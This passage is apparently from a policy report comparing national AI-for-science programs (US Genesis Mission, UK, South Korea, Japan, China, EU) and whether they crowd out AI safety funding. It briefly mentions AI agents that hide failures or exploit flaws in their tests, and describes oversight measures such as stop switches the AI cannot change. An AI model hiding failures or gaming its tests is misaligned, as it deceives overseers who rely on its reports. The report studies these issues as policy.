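The mission's most general safety work is on its shared platform. AIP reported that in December 2025 the department gave $30 million to Argonne for the Transformational AI Models Consortium (ModCon) and $40 million to four laboratories for the American Science Cloud. ModCon builds tools for all the mission's research teams. The Department of Energy's *What is ModCon?* (2026), a set of slides from April, lists eight people on ModCon's safety and security team and nine on its evaluation team, not counting liaisons from other groups.

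The safety team is building a set of AI agents to examine scientific models. The first agent reads a model's code, design, training method and sample outputs, and compiles a file on it. Other agents then estimate the uncertainty in its predictions, attack the model, propose defenses and try to explain its results. The researchers receive a report with suggested actions. They can run the checks on a laptop or set them to run automatically whenever the code changes, which should make testing easier to repeat.

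The evaluation team scores models on benchmarks and posts the results on a leaderboard. It also plans to examine unusual answers, rare cases and violations of known constraints, and eventually to have human experts review the results. This design is better than a leaderboard based on average accuracy alone, which would hide the violations that the faster grid tool missed in the earlier example.

The department has not published a separate budget for either team. If ModCon divided its $30 million evenly among its nine groups, the safety team would get about $3.3 million. That would pay for useful software, but it is very little for a team whose stated goal is to develop methods and safeguards that "guarantee" safety and security throughout the life of a scientific AI system.

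Another ModCon group is building models that update themselves when new data arrive, so a model could change after it passes its tests. The Department of Energy's *AI Security and Safety*, a guidance page for Genesis teams, tells researchers to repeat their tests after any material change to a model. For a model that updates every day, this will be practical only if the tests are largely automatic.

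The guidance is stronger than the challenge list in several other ways. Under the guidance, researchers should name the person who approves each consequential action, compare results with a method that doesn't use AI, and keep a way to stop the system that works regardless of what the model does. For laboratory equipment, the guidance includes safeguards missing from the list's autonomous laboratories entry: emergency stops must be in hardware or control software that the AI cannot change, and operators must be able to take over at any time.

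The page is a "practical starting point" and leaves enforcement to each institution's own safety and security rules. A university with an experienced safety office will probably apply the rules well, while a small company may have nobody to check that they are followed. The page also warns that agreement between two AI models doesn't show that either is correct. This applies to ModCon's own safety agents, which use language models to examine other models, so people will still need to review their reports.

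### What survived from earlier plans

The department's 2023 report on AI for science, energy and security set out six broad uses of AI, including programming, robotic laboratories and fast substitutes for simulations. Safety was not one of the six. In 2024 the department proposed a program called Frontiers in AI for Science, Security and Technology (FASST), which made safe, secure and trustworthy AI one of its four pillars, alongside data, computing and applications.

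The Genesis Mission also has four pillars, but the Department of Energy's March slides list them as infrastructure, data, models and partnerships. Safety is now the job of one team under models. This is a clear drop in rank, but it may not mean less work, because FASST was only a proposal and ModCon has staff and software.

Work on weapons risks is harder to find in the new plan. In its response to the department's questions about FASST, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2024) offered advice for "ongoing AI red-teaming and safety tests" on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The Genesis Mission still includes red-teaming, but mainly to protect scientific and security systems from attack or error. The February list does not include testing whether AI models could help people build weapons, although the government can do such testing outside the mission.

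### Oversight of dual-use research

An AI system can work as its developers intended and still be dangerous, because research that helps cure a disease may also help someone make it worse. Such research is called dual-use. Neither red-teaming a model for hidden faults nor checking its predictions would settle whether a particular experiment should go ahead.

*The Genesis Mission Executive Order* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2025), a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, points out that the mission began before the government had finished rewriting its rules for dangerous biological research. A May 2025 order had required the White House science office to replace the policy on dual-use research and enhanced pathogens, revise the rules for screening orders of synthetic DNA, and develop a strategy for research that receives no federal funding. By December, two federal agencies had banned funding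 for gain-of-function research, which can make pathogens more dangerous, but several of the other changes were unfinished.

The Genesis order requires the department to follow security rules on classified information, supply chains and cybersecurity, and to vet outside users of the platform carefully. But Sokhansanj and Arnold note that the order does not mention any new or existing biosafety regulations. They see the mission as a good opportunity to finish the biosafety rules, since faster research makes clear rules more important.

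The department has since acted on part of this. According to the March slides, experts from across the department are preparing a plan for cybersecurity and user vetting on the American Science Cloud. Vetting should keep out people with obvious bad intentions. It won't help much when a trusted biologist's AI system proposes an experiment with unexpected risks, because the risk then comes from what the experiment might produce, which the biologist may not know.

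In the general rules of its funding call, the department addresses dual use mainly by reminding applicants of export controls, which limit the transfer of sensitive technology to other countries. It also requires applicants to propose only research whose results they may publish. Publication lets other scientists check the work, but it is the wrong default for a dangerous result that nobody expected. Under the guidance for Genesis teams, AI outputs that describe dual-use methods may need review before anyone shares them, which partly covers this case.

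The July awards include a Yale University project on designing synthetic genomes with generative AI. Its title doesn't suggest a dangerous purpose, and better genome design could be very useful. But tools that design genomes reliably could be used for many purposes, so it would be wise to decide who reviews their uses before they are widely available.

Federal rules will also cover only part of the problem. Sokhansanj and Arnold ask what would happen if a private company used a federal AI model or dataset to plan experiments in its own laboratory. The government could attach conditions to access but would have less control over a company that built a similar platform with its own data. The executive order can't fill this gap alone because it can't create new legal powers.

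### Inside each project, or nobody's job

One view is that AI safety doesn't need its own challenge because it belongs in every project. Grid operators know which missed violations would cause a blackout, and nuclear chemists know which reactions an agent should never attempt. A separate safety program could easily produce general advice that neither group finds useful. Some research teams also want this work. When ModCon asked a small group of them for their main AI research needs, five teams listed adversarial evaluation, which ranked third out of 13.

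The other view is that no one will prioritize work that helps every project a little. A Phase I team that spends a week looking for rare failures has one less week to improve its results for the six-month review. If the team finds a serious fault, its own results may get worse, while other teams would get most of the benefit of a better testing method.

If each of the 284 small projects spent 2% of a $600,000 award on assurance, each would have $12,000, enough for someone to run existing tests for a few weeks but not to invent a better one. Pooled, the same money would total about $3.4 million. At $300,000 per researcher, that would pay for a group of 11 people for a year, who could take on a problem that no single project could solve.

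Both views are right about some of the work. The grid project should choose the acceptable error rate for a grid tool, and good statistical methods for measuring that rate already exist. Methods for testing AI agents are less mature. The department warns in its guidance that no single red-teaming tool covers every attack, and a team can't solve that problem just by testing more carefully with the tools it has.

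The case for a separate challenge is therefore strongest for agents that plan research, write code and control equipment. The cybersecurity topic could be a model, because its teams work on security problems that many sciences share. A similar topic on agents that hide failures or exploit flaws in their tests would cost about $14 million if it were the average size for a topic in the main call.

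## What other governments' lists ask AI for science to do

Britain and South Korea have each published a list of problems they want AI to help scientists solve. Japan and the European Union wrote broader lists of research goals before the Genesis Mission and have since added plans for AI in science. China has set national targets for how widely people use AI. The British, Korean, Japanese and EU lists do not include the safety of AI systems as a problem, and neither does the original Genesis list. But Britain pays more attention than the United States or South Korea to checking science that AI has helped produce.

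### Britain's five fields and one mission

The UK government's *AI for Science Strategy*, published on November 20, 2025, has five priority fields: engineering biology, fusion energy, materials science, medical research and quantum technologies. Officials chose them because Britain is already strong in them, they fit its industrial strategy, and AI might speed up their progress. An expert group gave independent advice, according to its terms of reference, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *AI for Science Strategy Expert Group* (2025). The strategy comes with up to £137 million of the £2 billion that the government is investing in AI between 2026 and 2030.

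Ministers launched only one mission at first, to "develop trial-ready drugs within 100 days by 2030", and planned to choose a handful more in 2026. They kept the number small to avoid spreading resources thinly, and IFP wants a shorter Genesis list for the same reason.

The British mission has a number and a deadline, which makes it more exact than nearly all the Genesis challenges. But the government hasn't defined when the 100 days begin. It notes in a footnote that a COVID-19 vaccine was available in 63 days because scientists had already developed the technology for other diseases. Counting from that earlier work would have given a total of many years. Officials could similarly meet the 100-day target by starting the count late.

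A trial-ready drug is also a proxy for a drug that works. Suppose a country sends 20 drugs a year into trials and two succeed. If AI triples the number of drugs but the success rate falls from 10% to 3%, fewer than two will succeed on average, and the country will have paid for three times as many trials. The mission's other aim, to help deploy new treatments faster, is closer to what patients want but has no numerical target.

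Some of the planned work should help keep the success rate up. The government wants better predictions of how the body absorbs and breaks down a drug and whether the drug is toxic. It has also put £8 million into OpenBind, a consortium that measures how drugs interact with proteins.

British officials plan to ask what data a problem needs and then pay to create it, whereas Gil, describing the Genesis Mission, preferred problems whose data already let models improve with scale. The officials argue that materials science, fluid dynamics and neuroscience have no equivalent of AlphaFold because nobody has built them an equivalent of the Protein Data Bank. Their approach should make it easier to choose an important problem that lacks data, although they still favored fields in which Britain was already strong.

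The government also plans three to five pilots to collect "dark data", such as unpublished failed experiments. If chemists publish the ten reactions that worked and leave out the 90 that didn't, a model trained on their papers will have no failures to learn from.

Britain allocates computing time largely according to its list. Teams in the priority fields could apply until December 21, 2025, for 200,000 to 1 million GPU hours (one GPU hour is one AI chip running for an hour), according to the Henry Royce Institute's *Government launches AI for Science Strategy*. A project that serves a mission may get up to 1.4 million hours within two weeks, enough to run about 4,200 chips day and night. That is roughly 80% of the capacity of the country's large public AI computers, so a mission could briefly displace most other work on them.

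Since then, UKRI, the main public research funder, has taken on much of the delivery. By 2031 it wants "faster, reproducible science across disciplines". Adding reproducibility to the speed goal is useful because a fast result has little value if another laboratory can't repeat it.

### How Britain plans to check AI-assisted science

Three of the British strategy's 15 actions deal with whether scientists can trust AI.

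The first action covers autonomous laboratories and AI systems that attempt the whole research process. The government cites a robot chemist in Liverpool that ran 688 experiments in eight days and found a new catalyst without human intervention. At about 86 experiments a day, the robot could repeat a wrong instruction many times before anyone noticed. The government will fund more laboratories of this kind. It also promises a framework for safely deploying AI systems that do research from start to finish, which will cover risks in particular fields, such as biological security.

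The British promise of a framework has no equivalent in the Genesis entry on autonomous laboratories. But it comes with no deadline, budget or minimum safeguards, and the government will write the framework with the teams building the systems. Those teams know the most about how their systems fail, but also have a reason to prefer light rules.

Another action funds research on how AI is changing science. A government unit has supported 18 early-career researchers studying subjects such as AI in peer review and the use of synthetic data, and will survey researchers across the country. Ministers want to know how scientists will adapt to tools that "can hallucinate or make errors".

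This comes closer than anything on the Genesis list to making trustworthiness a research problem in its own right, but its subject is the quality of science rather than the behavior of AI systems. For example, one of the 18 might find that AI-written literature reviews leave out important papers. Someone else would still have to work out why the model omits them and how to train a model that includes them.

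The third action supports public benchmarks modeled on CASP, the protein structure prediction competition. The government suggests one for the structural materials in fusion plants, which would compare predictions with reliable measurements of tiny defects. This is a good idea, though fusion researchers probably can't produce new measurements as quickly as biologists produce protein structures. Such a benchmark is also a form of result verification, so it wouldn't reveal an agent that predicts defects accurately but hides its failed experiments.

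As part of the drug mission, the government commits to working with the medicines regulator and other bodies so that regulators can evaluate evidence from AI models of toxicity and from simulated clinical trials. This may be the strongest safeguard in the strategy, because a regulator can refuse a drug if the evidence is weak, while benchmark organizers can only publish a low score.

UKRI has since made responsible and trustworthy AI one of its six priorities for AI spending, Public Sector Executive reported. That priority covers all of UKRI's AI work, not just AI for science, and Britain funds alignment research separately.

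### South Korea's twelve missions

South Korean officials called their plan a "Korean-style Genesis Mission" when they announced it in February 2026, according to Asia Business Daily's *Korea Launches Its Own 'Genesis Mission'*. The formal document, the Ministry of Science and ICT's *K-Moonshot Promotion Strategy* (2026), is dated February 25 and includes a one-page summary of the American program. The strategy proposes 12 missions for AI to help solve by 2035.

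The ministry gathered candidate missions from research institutes and funding agencies, and from a public contest that drew 1,786 ideas between mid-December and mid-January. Officials judged the candidates by criteria including the future market, the strength of foreign competition, Korea's strengths and how well AI could be applied. Expert panels and other ministries then reviewed the candidates.

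This process was more open than the American one, since the executive order behind the Genesis Mission does not provide for public comment. But the contest's influence on the choice of fields is hard to judge. The ministry already had 12 candidates when it was due to review the main public proposals in late February and early March, and the missions it confirmed in March cover the same 12 fields. The ministry's published criteria also omit public need, so it could easily pass over a disease with many patients but a small market in favor of a promising export.

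The targets are mostly technical, and more of them are measurable than on the Genesis list. The table shows seven of the 12 missions.

| Mission | First goal | Final goal |
|---|---|---|
| Drug development | AI methods to propose, design and optimize drugs by 2030 | Ten blockbuster drugs by 2035 |
| Nuclear-powered ships | Basic design and tests of main equipment by 2029 | Full design finished and construction begun by 2035 |
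| Fusion | Design of a demonstration reactor by 2030 | Electricity from the reactor by 2035 |
| Solar cells | 30% efficiency on 200 cm² by 2030 | 35% efficiency on 800 cm² by 2035 |
| Humanoid robots | Robots for housework and care by 2030 | Robots that live alongside people by 2035 |
| Rare earths | Full replacement of heavy rare earths by 2030 | Sharp cut in use of light rare earths by 2033 |
| AI scientist | Researchers and AI working together on hypotheses and experiments by 2030 | Fully autonomous discovery by 2035 |

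The solar target is the best designed. Tiny laboratory cells usually reach higher efficiencies than large ones, so a team with only an efficiency target could meet it with a cell too small to be useful. The ministry prevented this by specifying the area as well. It also wants cells that are cheap and durable but set no number for either, so engineers might still meet the target with a panel that wears out quickly.

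The drug target has a different weakness. A blockbuster is a drug with very high sales, so the target favors treatments for common diseases in rich countries.

Twelve directors took up their posts on May 27, 2026, according to Asia Business Daily's *Ministry of Science and ICT Launches "K-Moonshot" Project with Official Ceremony*. Most come from universities and government research institutes, while company chief executives lead the missions on humanoid robots and the AI scientist. The ministry intends to let the directors change a project's goals and decide whether it moves to the next stage. That power could limit metric fixation, because a director who saw a team improving its score without improving the technology could change the metric.

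By June, it was unclear whether the directors had enough power to do this. The Science and Technology Policy Institute, a Korean think tank, argued that the directors needed control over budgets and the authority to modify projects (Park, 2026, *Budget Authority for Program Directors Crucial for 'K-Moonshot' Success*). The institute also thought the program should shift its attention from choosing missions to carrying them out.

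Officials expected related projects to total about 500 billion won in 2027, or roughly $340 million at the exchange rate in the ministry's document. They also plan to set aside about 8,000 advanced AI chips. The 500 billion won includes projects that other programs were already planning, and the ministry intends to link existing research to the missions where it fits. As with Genesis, some of the money will therefore pay for work that would have gone ahead without the missions.

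South Korea announced another list on August 12, less than three months after the launch. Its seven technology projects include nuclear energy, quantum computing, space and biotechnology, according to DZRH News' *South Korea unveils future technology projects, targets moon landing by 2030* (2026). K-Moonshot already has missions in all four fields, so a quantum laboratory may have to choose which list to write its next proposal for.

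### Measuring productivity by citations

Like the United States, South Korea wants to double research productivity, but it has set a deadline of 2030 and chosen a measure. The Ministry of Science and ICT will use the country's share of the top 1% most-cited papers, which it wants to raise from 4.1% in 2023 to 8.2%.

Outsiders can check that figure, which is an advantage over the American goal. But it doesn't measure productivity, because it doesn't account for how many people or how much money produced the papers. A share also depends on what other countries do. If AI helped every country produce twice as much excellent research, Korea's share would stay at 4.1% and the government would miss its target.

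The citation target could also affect which topics scientists choose. As evidence that AI works, the ministry cites Hao and colleagues' finding that scientists who use it publish more papers and receive more citations. It omits their finding that research using AI covers a narrower range of topics, which matters a great deal for a country that plans to measure its success by citations. A young chemist who wants to help meet the target would do better to join a crowded field, where many people could cite the work, than to start a new one.

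An earlier Korean program focused more on products. From 1992 to 2001, the G7 Project spent about 3.6 trillion won, more than half of it private money, to bring Korea to the level of the seven leading scientific nations. The ministry credits it with a Korean high-speed train, a 256-megabit memory chip and the first commercial use of CDMA, a mobile phone technology. Products like these are much easier to assess than the value of a highly cited paper. Many K-Moonshot missions have similarly concrete goals, which will probably be a better guide to the program's success than its citation target.

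### Trust and safety in the Korean missions

Two of the 12 missions include work on the trustworthiness and safety of AI, and both concern physical AI, meaning AI that controls machines. In the mission on humanoid robots, two national research institutes are responsible for "trust and safety technology". One of them has a similar task in the mission on general-purpose physical AI, so that people can use the technology more widely outside the laboratory.

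The ministry goes further than the civilian entries on the Genesis list by naming the institutes responsible, but it doesn't specify what they should build. For a robot that lifts a patient out of bed, they could set a limit on its grip force, design a test of whether it recognizes when someone is in pain, or issue a certificate that reassures buyers. The certificate would do little for the patient unless it depended on the limit and the test.

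The AI scientist mission has no such assignment, although it also involves robots. The ministry wants automated laboratories that run experiments around the clock, and it plans guidelines on the quality of their data but doesn't mention any on safe operation. The mission does include having researchers and AI verify experiments together, and the national center supporting K-Moonshot will help test models on benchmarks, but these steps check results and performance rather than stop dangerous experiments.

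The semiconductor mission aims to build fast, low-power chips for "artificial superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than people. None of the 12 missions includes research on how to control such a system, though a chip program wouldn't be the natural place for that work.

### Japan's longer timetable

Japan's Moonshot program dates from 2018 and influenced the Korean one. Its ten goals, as the Korean ministry summarizes them, include very early prediction of disease, AI robots that live alongside people, fault-tolerant quantum computers, varied uses of fusion energy, and weather control to reduce storm and flood damage. Japan's main science policy council chose nine of the goals, and the government's health strategy office chose the other.

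Most of the goals describe a result and leave the method open. A team working on storms could use AI, a new kind of cloud seeding or both, whereas a Genesis team has to use AI. Leaving the method open avoids some of Polanyi's objection to central planning, because researchers keep more control over how they reach the government's goal.

The timetable is also much longer. In each project's third, fifth, eighth and tenth years, managers decide whether to speed it up, slow it down or end it, and the council decides in the fifth year whether to keep each goal. Three years is long enough to test how a battery ages, which a team could not do before the Genesis Mission's six-month review. But a weak project can spend public money for three years before its first such review, although projects with companies face extra checks.

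Japan has since adopted a separate policy for AI in science. It plans to concentrate investment in 17 fields, according to *Global Insight* (2026), a newsletter from South Korea's National Research Foundation. That is more than three times as many fields as Britain chose, and closer to the broad American approach.

### China's adoption targets and posted problems

China's cabinet, the State Council, released its "AI Plus" plan on August 26, 2025. The plan covers six areas: science and technology, industry, consumption, people's well-being, governance and global cooperation, according to China Daily's *China issues guideline to accelerate 'AI Plus' integration across key sectors* (2025).

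The main targets in China's "AI+" plan are for adoption of new AI devices and agents, which should exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030, according to SESEC's *China Officially Released "AI+" Action Plan*. These targets apply to the country as a whole and would be a poor measure of success in science. Suppose 90 of 100 laboratories use an AI agent, but 80 of them use it only to tidy their lists of references. Adoption is 90%, but AI has influenced the research itself in at most ten laboratories.

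The State Council (2025) also stresses open-source AI, meaning models that anyone can download and run. That could help with verification, because outsiders can more easily test a model they can run themselves. Outside programmers exposed the flaw in Sakana AI's speed results this way.

Chinese agencies often use *jiebang guashuai*, roughly "take down the notice and take command", for particular technical problems. An agency or company publishes a notice describing a problem it can't solve, usually with performance requirements, a deadline and a budget. Any capable team can bid, whatever its rank or reputation. Experts choose a winner, or sometimes several teams to work in parallel. The winning team signs an agreement with milestones, and the organization that posted the problem checks the results against its original requirements.

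Suppose a carmaker posts a request for a solid electrolyte that lets a battery keep 80% of its capacity after 2,000 charges. A team with an AI model could use calculated conductivity to search for candidates, but it couldn't submit the calculation as its final result. Genesis applicants, by contrast, propose their own measures, so they have more freedom to choose an easy one.

The method depends heavily on whoever writes the notice. If the carmaker forgets to ask how the battery behaves in a crash, every bidder will have the same reason to ignore crash safety. The US Air Force study is also a warning against describing a need too narrowly, although opening the contest to unknown teams may partly offset that disadvantage.

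### The European Union's institute and its earlier Missions

The European Commission's *A European Strategy for Artificial Intelligence in Science* (October 8, 2025) prepared the way for the Resource for AI Science in Europe (RAISE), a virtual institute that brings together computing power, data, expertise and funding. Its €107 million pilot is meant to help fields such as health care, environmental research and disaster prediction, according to ERA Portal Austria's *Commission unveils RAISE virtual institute to drive AI breakthroughs in science* (2025).

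The Commission has also set aside €600 million to give researchers and startups access to very large AI computing centers, and €58 million for networks to train and attract scientists, European Pharmaceutical Review reported. It wants to double the yearly AI spending of Horizon Europe, the EU's main research program, to more than €3 billion, a target the EU could meet whether or not the research leads to discoveries.

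RAISE pools resources and lets researchers bring their own problems. The EU has more experience of choosing problems centrally through its five Missions, which began in 2021 with €1.9 billion. The Missions cover cancer, climate adaptation, seas and rivers, carbon-neutral cities, and healthy soil.

The Missions' numerical targets differ in whether they measure results. The cities Mission's target is a result, 100 climate-neutral cities by 2030, though officials still have to define what counts as neutral. The soil Mission's target is 100 "living labs" and demonstration sites, which might not make any soil healthier unless farmers elsewhere copy what they see there.

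Less than two years after the Missions began, the European Commission assessed them against eight criteria, including whether each was feasible, measurable and time-bound. The assessment relied on "self-assessments" for each Mission. The people running a program know it best, but they are unlikely to conclude that its goal can't be measured.

Outside opinion was harsher. In Science|Business' *Three years after their launch*, Otmar Wiestler, then president of Germany's Helmholtz Association of research centers, complained that the money was "just distributed at large scale", with no focus on quality. His organization competes for the same funds, so his view isn't neutral, but it matches a common worry about missions that try to include everyone.

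The EU's auditors have looked more closely at AI funding than at the Missions. In May 2024, the European Court of Auditors criticized the Commission for missing performance indicators, failing to check on projects after they ended, and lacking an accurate overview of the AI projects it had funded, according to Science|Business' *EU missed artificial intelligence targets due to Horizon Europe delay, auditors find* (2024). The Commission rejected AI-specific targets. Without an accurate overview of projects, officials would find it hard to tell whether RAISE had redirected any research or only renamed existing projects.

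The auditors raised a related problem in January 2026, when they reviewed plans for the next Horizon Europe. Most of the proposed indicators measure outputs rather than results (ERA Portal Austria, *European Court of Auditors issues opinions on ECF and Horizon Europe*, 2026). An output is something a project produces, such as a paper or a trained model, while a result is a change it causes, such as an earlier flood warning. The distinction will matter more as the budget grows. The Commission has proposed €175 billion for 2028 to 2034, with the Missions still included (European Court of Auditors, 2026). The auditors plan to report in 2027 on how well Horizon Europe is governed.

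### How general the American pattern is

The table at the end applies the four levels used for the Genesis Mission to each list. It counts Britain's five priority fields and its drug mission as six problems. It omits the British actions on trust and benchmarks because they support the whole program, much as the Department of Energy's shared platform does. The Japanese goals, the EU Missions, and Korea's semiconductor and quantum missions are coded from their titles alone, so the projects under them may include checks that the table misses.

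The most reliable comparison is between the American, British and Korean lists, because all three set out problems for AI to help solve. None of their 44 problems is at the top level. A looser reading would move Korea's two physical AI missions up to "named task", since the ministry assigned safety work to specific institutes, but safety still wouldn't be the subject of either. The zeros for Japan and the EU are much less informative, because nobody would expect a program on soil or cancer to include AI alignment.

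The three governments also tend to put safeguards in areas where a mistake could injure someone directly and officials are used to asking for evidence of safety. The United States specifies checks for nuclear security, Britain specifies one for approving medicines, and Korea mentions safety mainly for household robots. AI systems that plan and run research are newer, and only Britain promised a framework for deploying them safely.

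The table excludes China's AI Plus plan because it sets adoption targets, and the EU's RAISE because it pools resources. It also omits the problems that Chinese agencies post for bidding and the China Association for Science and Technology's yearly lists of major scientific questions. The pattern therefore holds for three countries with similar programs, and it would be premature to extend it to China.

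| List | Problems | Subject | Named task | Passing mention | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States: Genesis Mission, February 2026 | 26 | 0 | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| United Kingdom: priority fields and first mission | 6 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| South Korea: K-Moonshot | 12 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 9 |
| Japan: Moonshot goals (titles only) | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| European Union: Missions (titles only) | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

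## Whether challenge lists crowd out AI safety and alignment research

A challenge list crowds out AI safety research if people do less of it than they would have without the list. Leaving safety off a list may not have this effect, because other programs may still fund it. A fall in safety's share of AI research doesn't prove crowding out, because safety funding can grow while its share shrinks. For example, a government might spend 100 on AI research, including 2 on safety, and then 130, including 2.2 on safety, a year after publishing a list. Safety's share would fall from 2% to 1.7%, but safety researchers would have 10% more money.

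Those researchers could still have received less money than they would have without the list. If safety spending would otherwise have reached 3, the list cost them 0.8. Simply counting safety research doesn't measure that loss.

### How much AI research is about safety

According to the latest estimate, in *Whose Safety?* (2026), safety papers grew from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, or from 0.5% to 6.4% of papers accepted at AI research venues.

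Estimates of safety research's share of AI research vary widely depending on which papers researchers count. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) counts 1,178 papers on safety and reliability among 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, or 12.5%. According to ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, an analysis of a much broader collection of articles, safety research grew by 312% between 2018 and 2023 but remained about 2% of AI research because the rest of the field was growing too.

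All three counts end before most Genesis teams received any money, so they can serve only as a baseline. If safety's share of AI research later falls below the trend in *Whose Safety?*, that alone would not show crowding out. The share grew so fast between 2020 and 2025 that, at the same rate, it would reach 100% in less than six years, so its growth has to slow at some point with or without the list.

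A fairer test would compare machine learning groups at American universities that won many Genesis awards with similar groups that won few. If only the groups with many awards began publishing fewer safety papers, Genesis would be a likely cause. Nobody seems to have done this study yet, and the awards are too recent for it to find much.

### American safety programs

NSF had a dedicated safety program well before Genesis. In *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), NSF and two philanthropic funders, Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, invited proposals for research on AI systems that stay safe during extreme events and on ways to detect unsafe behavior. NSF announced $10.9 million for this work. It has since archived the program, whose last proposal deadline was in January 2024. That was 22 months before President Trump signed the Genesis order, so Genesis can't be the reason the program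 ended.

America's AI Action Plan, which the White House published in July 2025, proposed a DARPA-led program on interpretability (working out why a model behaves as it does), control (keeping a model to its operators' intent) and adversarial robustness (resisting deliberate attack). According to IAPS, an AI policy think tank, the plan also gave these topics a place in the next national strategy for AI research. The news site Breaking Defense reported that the plan also included AI hackathons open to outside experts.

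DARPA, NSF and the government's AI testing center have since turned the proposal into a challenge list. DARPA's *AI Forge* (June 2026) sets out 15 challenges for university teams, five on each topic. One is to build models that recognize the limits of their competence and stop to ask for guidance. According to *AI Forge*, models fail to do this partly because their training objectives don't capture what people want, which is a central problem in alignment research. The United States therefore has a government challenge list for AI safety, separate from Genesis. Another of the 15 challenges covers interactions among several AI agents, which an IAPS researcher had wanted the program to include.

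AI Forge is mainly for national security and its list gives no budget, so it is not a straightforward replacement for the NSF program. DARPA explains that these problems need public money because they have no immediate commercial payoff, so companies give them low priority. A year earlier, the Washington think tank CNAS (2025) had made a similar case for federal research on robustness and interpretability.

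The testing center is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The center recently became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. It gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

### British safety programs

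Britain's AI Security Institute started a fund for alignment research shortly before the government published its AI for Science Strategy. The institute's *Announcing the Alignment Project* (July 30, 2025) put the fund at over £15 million. In the government's launch statement, Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, called alignment "one of the most urgent and under-resourced challenges of our time."

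By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, and had awarded grants to 60 projects in eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. That is about £450,000 per project. The UK AI Security Institute also gave 20 projects smaller grants of up to £200,000 each for work on protecting systems that society depends on, such as hospitals and financial markets, according to its *Strengthening AI Resilience*.

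The other large British program is Safeguarded AI, which has £59 million from ARIA, a government agency that funds ambitious research. The program originally aimed to show that AI could do useful work in dangerous settings with mathematical guarantees of safety. ARIA hoped this would persuade governments and companies to deploy powerful AI only with such guarantees.

The program changed direction in November 2025, when ARIA canceled a competition for a team that would have developed specialized AI to work with the program's verification tools. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, then the program's director, explained that general AI models were improving faster than expected and would probably gain many of the same abilities anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million it had set aside for that work to the verification tools, which help people and AI systems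 write proofs that software or a control system behaves as intended.

ARIA published this explanation eight days after the government published its AI for Science Strategy. The timing is weak evidence that science displaced safety, because the money stayed inside the safety program and Dalrymple's explanation has nothing to do with the strategy.

The program's budget was £59 million both before and after the change, so a table of budgets would not show that the change affected what the money buys. Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI*, the program's revised plan from May 2026, that international agreement on requiring guarantees for powerful AI now looks less likely. The program therefore concentrates on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity, and is due to end in late 2027. It has put £22 million from ARIA into eight projects that test whether AI can help prove that widely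 used software and hardware are secure. This work is valuable but further from the original question of how to govern very powerful AI.

### Safety and science spending side by side

| Date | Safety and alignment | AI for science |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 to January 2024 | US: $10.9 million for NSF's safety program | |
| Early 2024 | UK: first plan for Safeguarded AI, now £59 million | |
| July 2025 | US: AI Action Plan; UK: Alignment Project, over £15 million | |
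| November 2025 | UK: £18 million moved within Safeguarded AI | US: Genesis order; UK: strategy with up to £137 million |
| December 2025 | | US: $320 million, mostly for national laboratories |
| February 2026 | UK: Alignment Project at £27 million | US: list of 26 challenges |
| March 2026 | | US: main Genesis call, $294 million |
| June 2026 | US: AI Forge list, no budget given | US and Japan: $1 billion partnership |
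| July 2026 | | US: more than $5 billion in commitments |
| November 2026 | US: testing center at $10 million a year | |

The partnership with Japan made it the first foreign participant in Genesis, GovConWire reported.

The United States and Britain divide their spending between AI for science and AI safety very differently. The Department of Energy put over $250 million of its own budget into the Genesis research awards it announced in July, according to AIP. That is at least 25 times CAISSI's yearly budget of $10 million. If CAISSI's budget is one-eighth of the AI Security Institute's, the British institute gets about $80 million a year. Britain's AI for Science Strategy would cost about £30 million a year, or roughly $40 million, if the government spread the money evenly to 2030. On these estimates, Britain spends about twice as much each year on the institute as on the strategy.

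These comparisons are rough because both countries also pay for AI in science in other ways, and CAISSI mostly tests models rather than funding researchers. The American figure also leaves out AI Forge and the safety work within Genesis. But the gap between the countries is too large for those omissions to explain easily, and it suggests that a government can pursue AI for science and still spend heavily on safety.

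### Whether Genesis took safety's money

None of these programs offers evidence that money moved from safety research to an AI-for-science list. NSF's program closed too early to show such a shift, ARIA kept its money within Safeguarded AI, and the Alignment Project grew after Britain published its strategy.

If challenge lists displace safety research in the future, it will most likely happen at NSF. The agency funded the earlier safety program and is a partner in AI Forge, but it also has to contribute to the $5 billion for Genesis while the administration seeks to cut NSF's budget by more than half. If NSF has to choose between an ordinary grant on robust machine learning and an AI project for a listed challenge, the listed project will probably have an advantage. A decline in safety funding would not necessarily be due to Genesis, though, since the Energy Department's nuclear physics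 research shrank in 2026 mainly for other reasons.

Genesis money could also have paid for safety research that nobody had planned. That is a large opportunity cost, but it counts as crowding out only if the government would otherwise have spent the money on safety.

### People and computing time

There is no direct evidence that Genesis has drawn people away from safety research. The Department of Energy counts 297 projects in the mission's first year. If each employed two machine learning specialists, and one in 20 of them would otherwise have worked on safety, safety research would lose about 30 people. That loss would be noticeable in a field where the main British fund supports 60 projects, but both assumptions are guesses.

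Myers found that scientists rarely move far from their earlier work, which suggests that Genesis is most likely to attract safety researchers who specialize in subjects its teams need, such as uncertainty estimates and formal verification. Many of them would do similar work on scientific systems, so the subject of safety research would change more than the amount. Researchers who study whether chatbots deceive their users would probably be less likely to leave, because they would have to change direction much further.

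Some programs are also training more people. In 2026, NSF expanded its cybersecurity scholarships to cover the security of AI systems. This will help defend those systems against attacks, but will probably do less for alignment.

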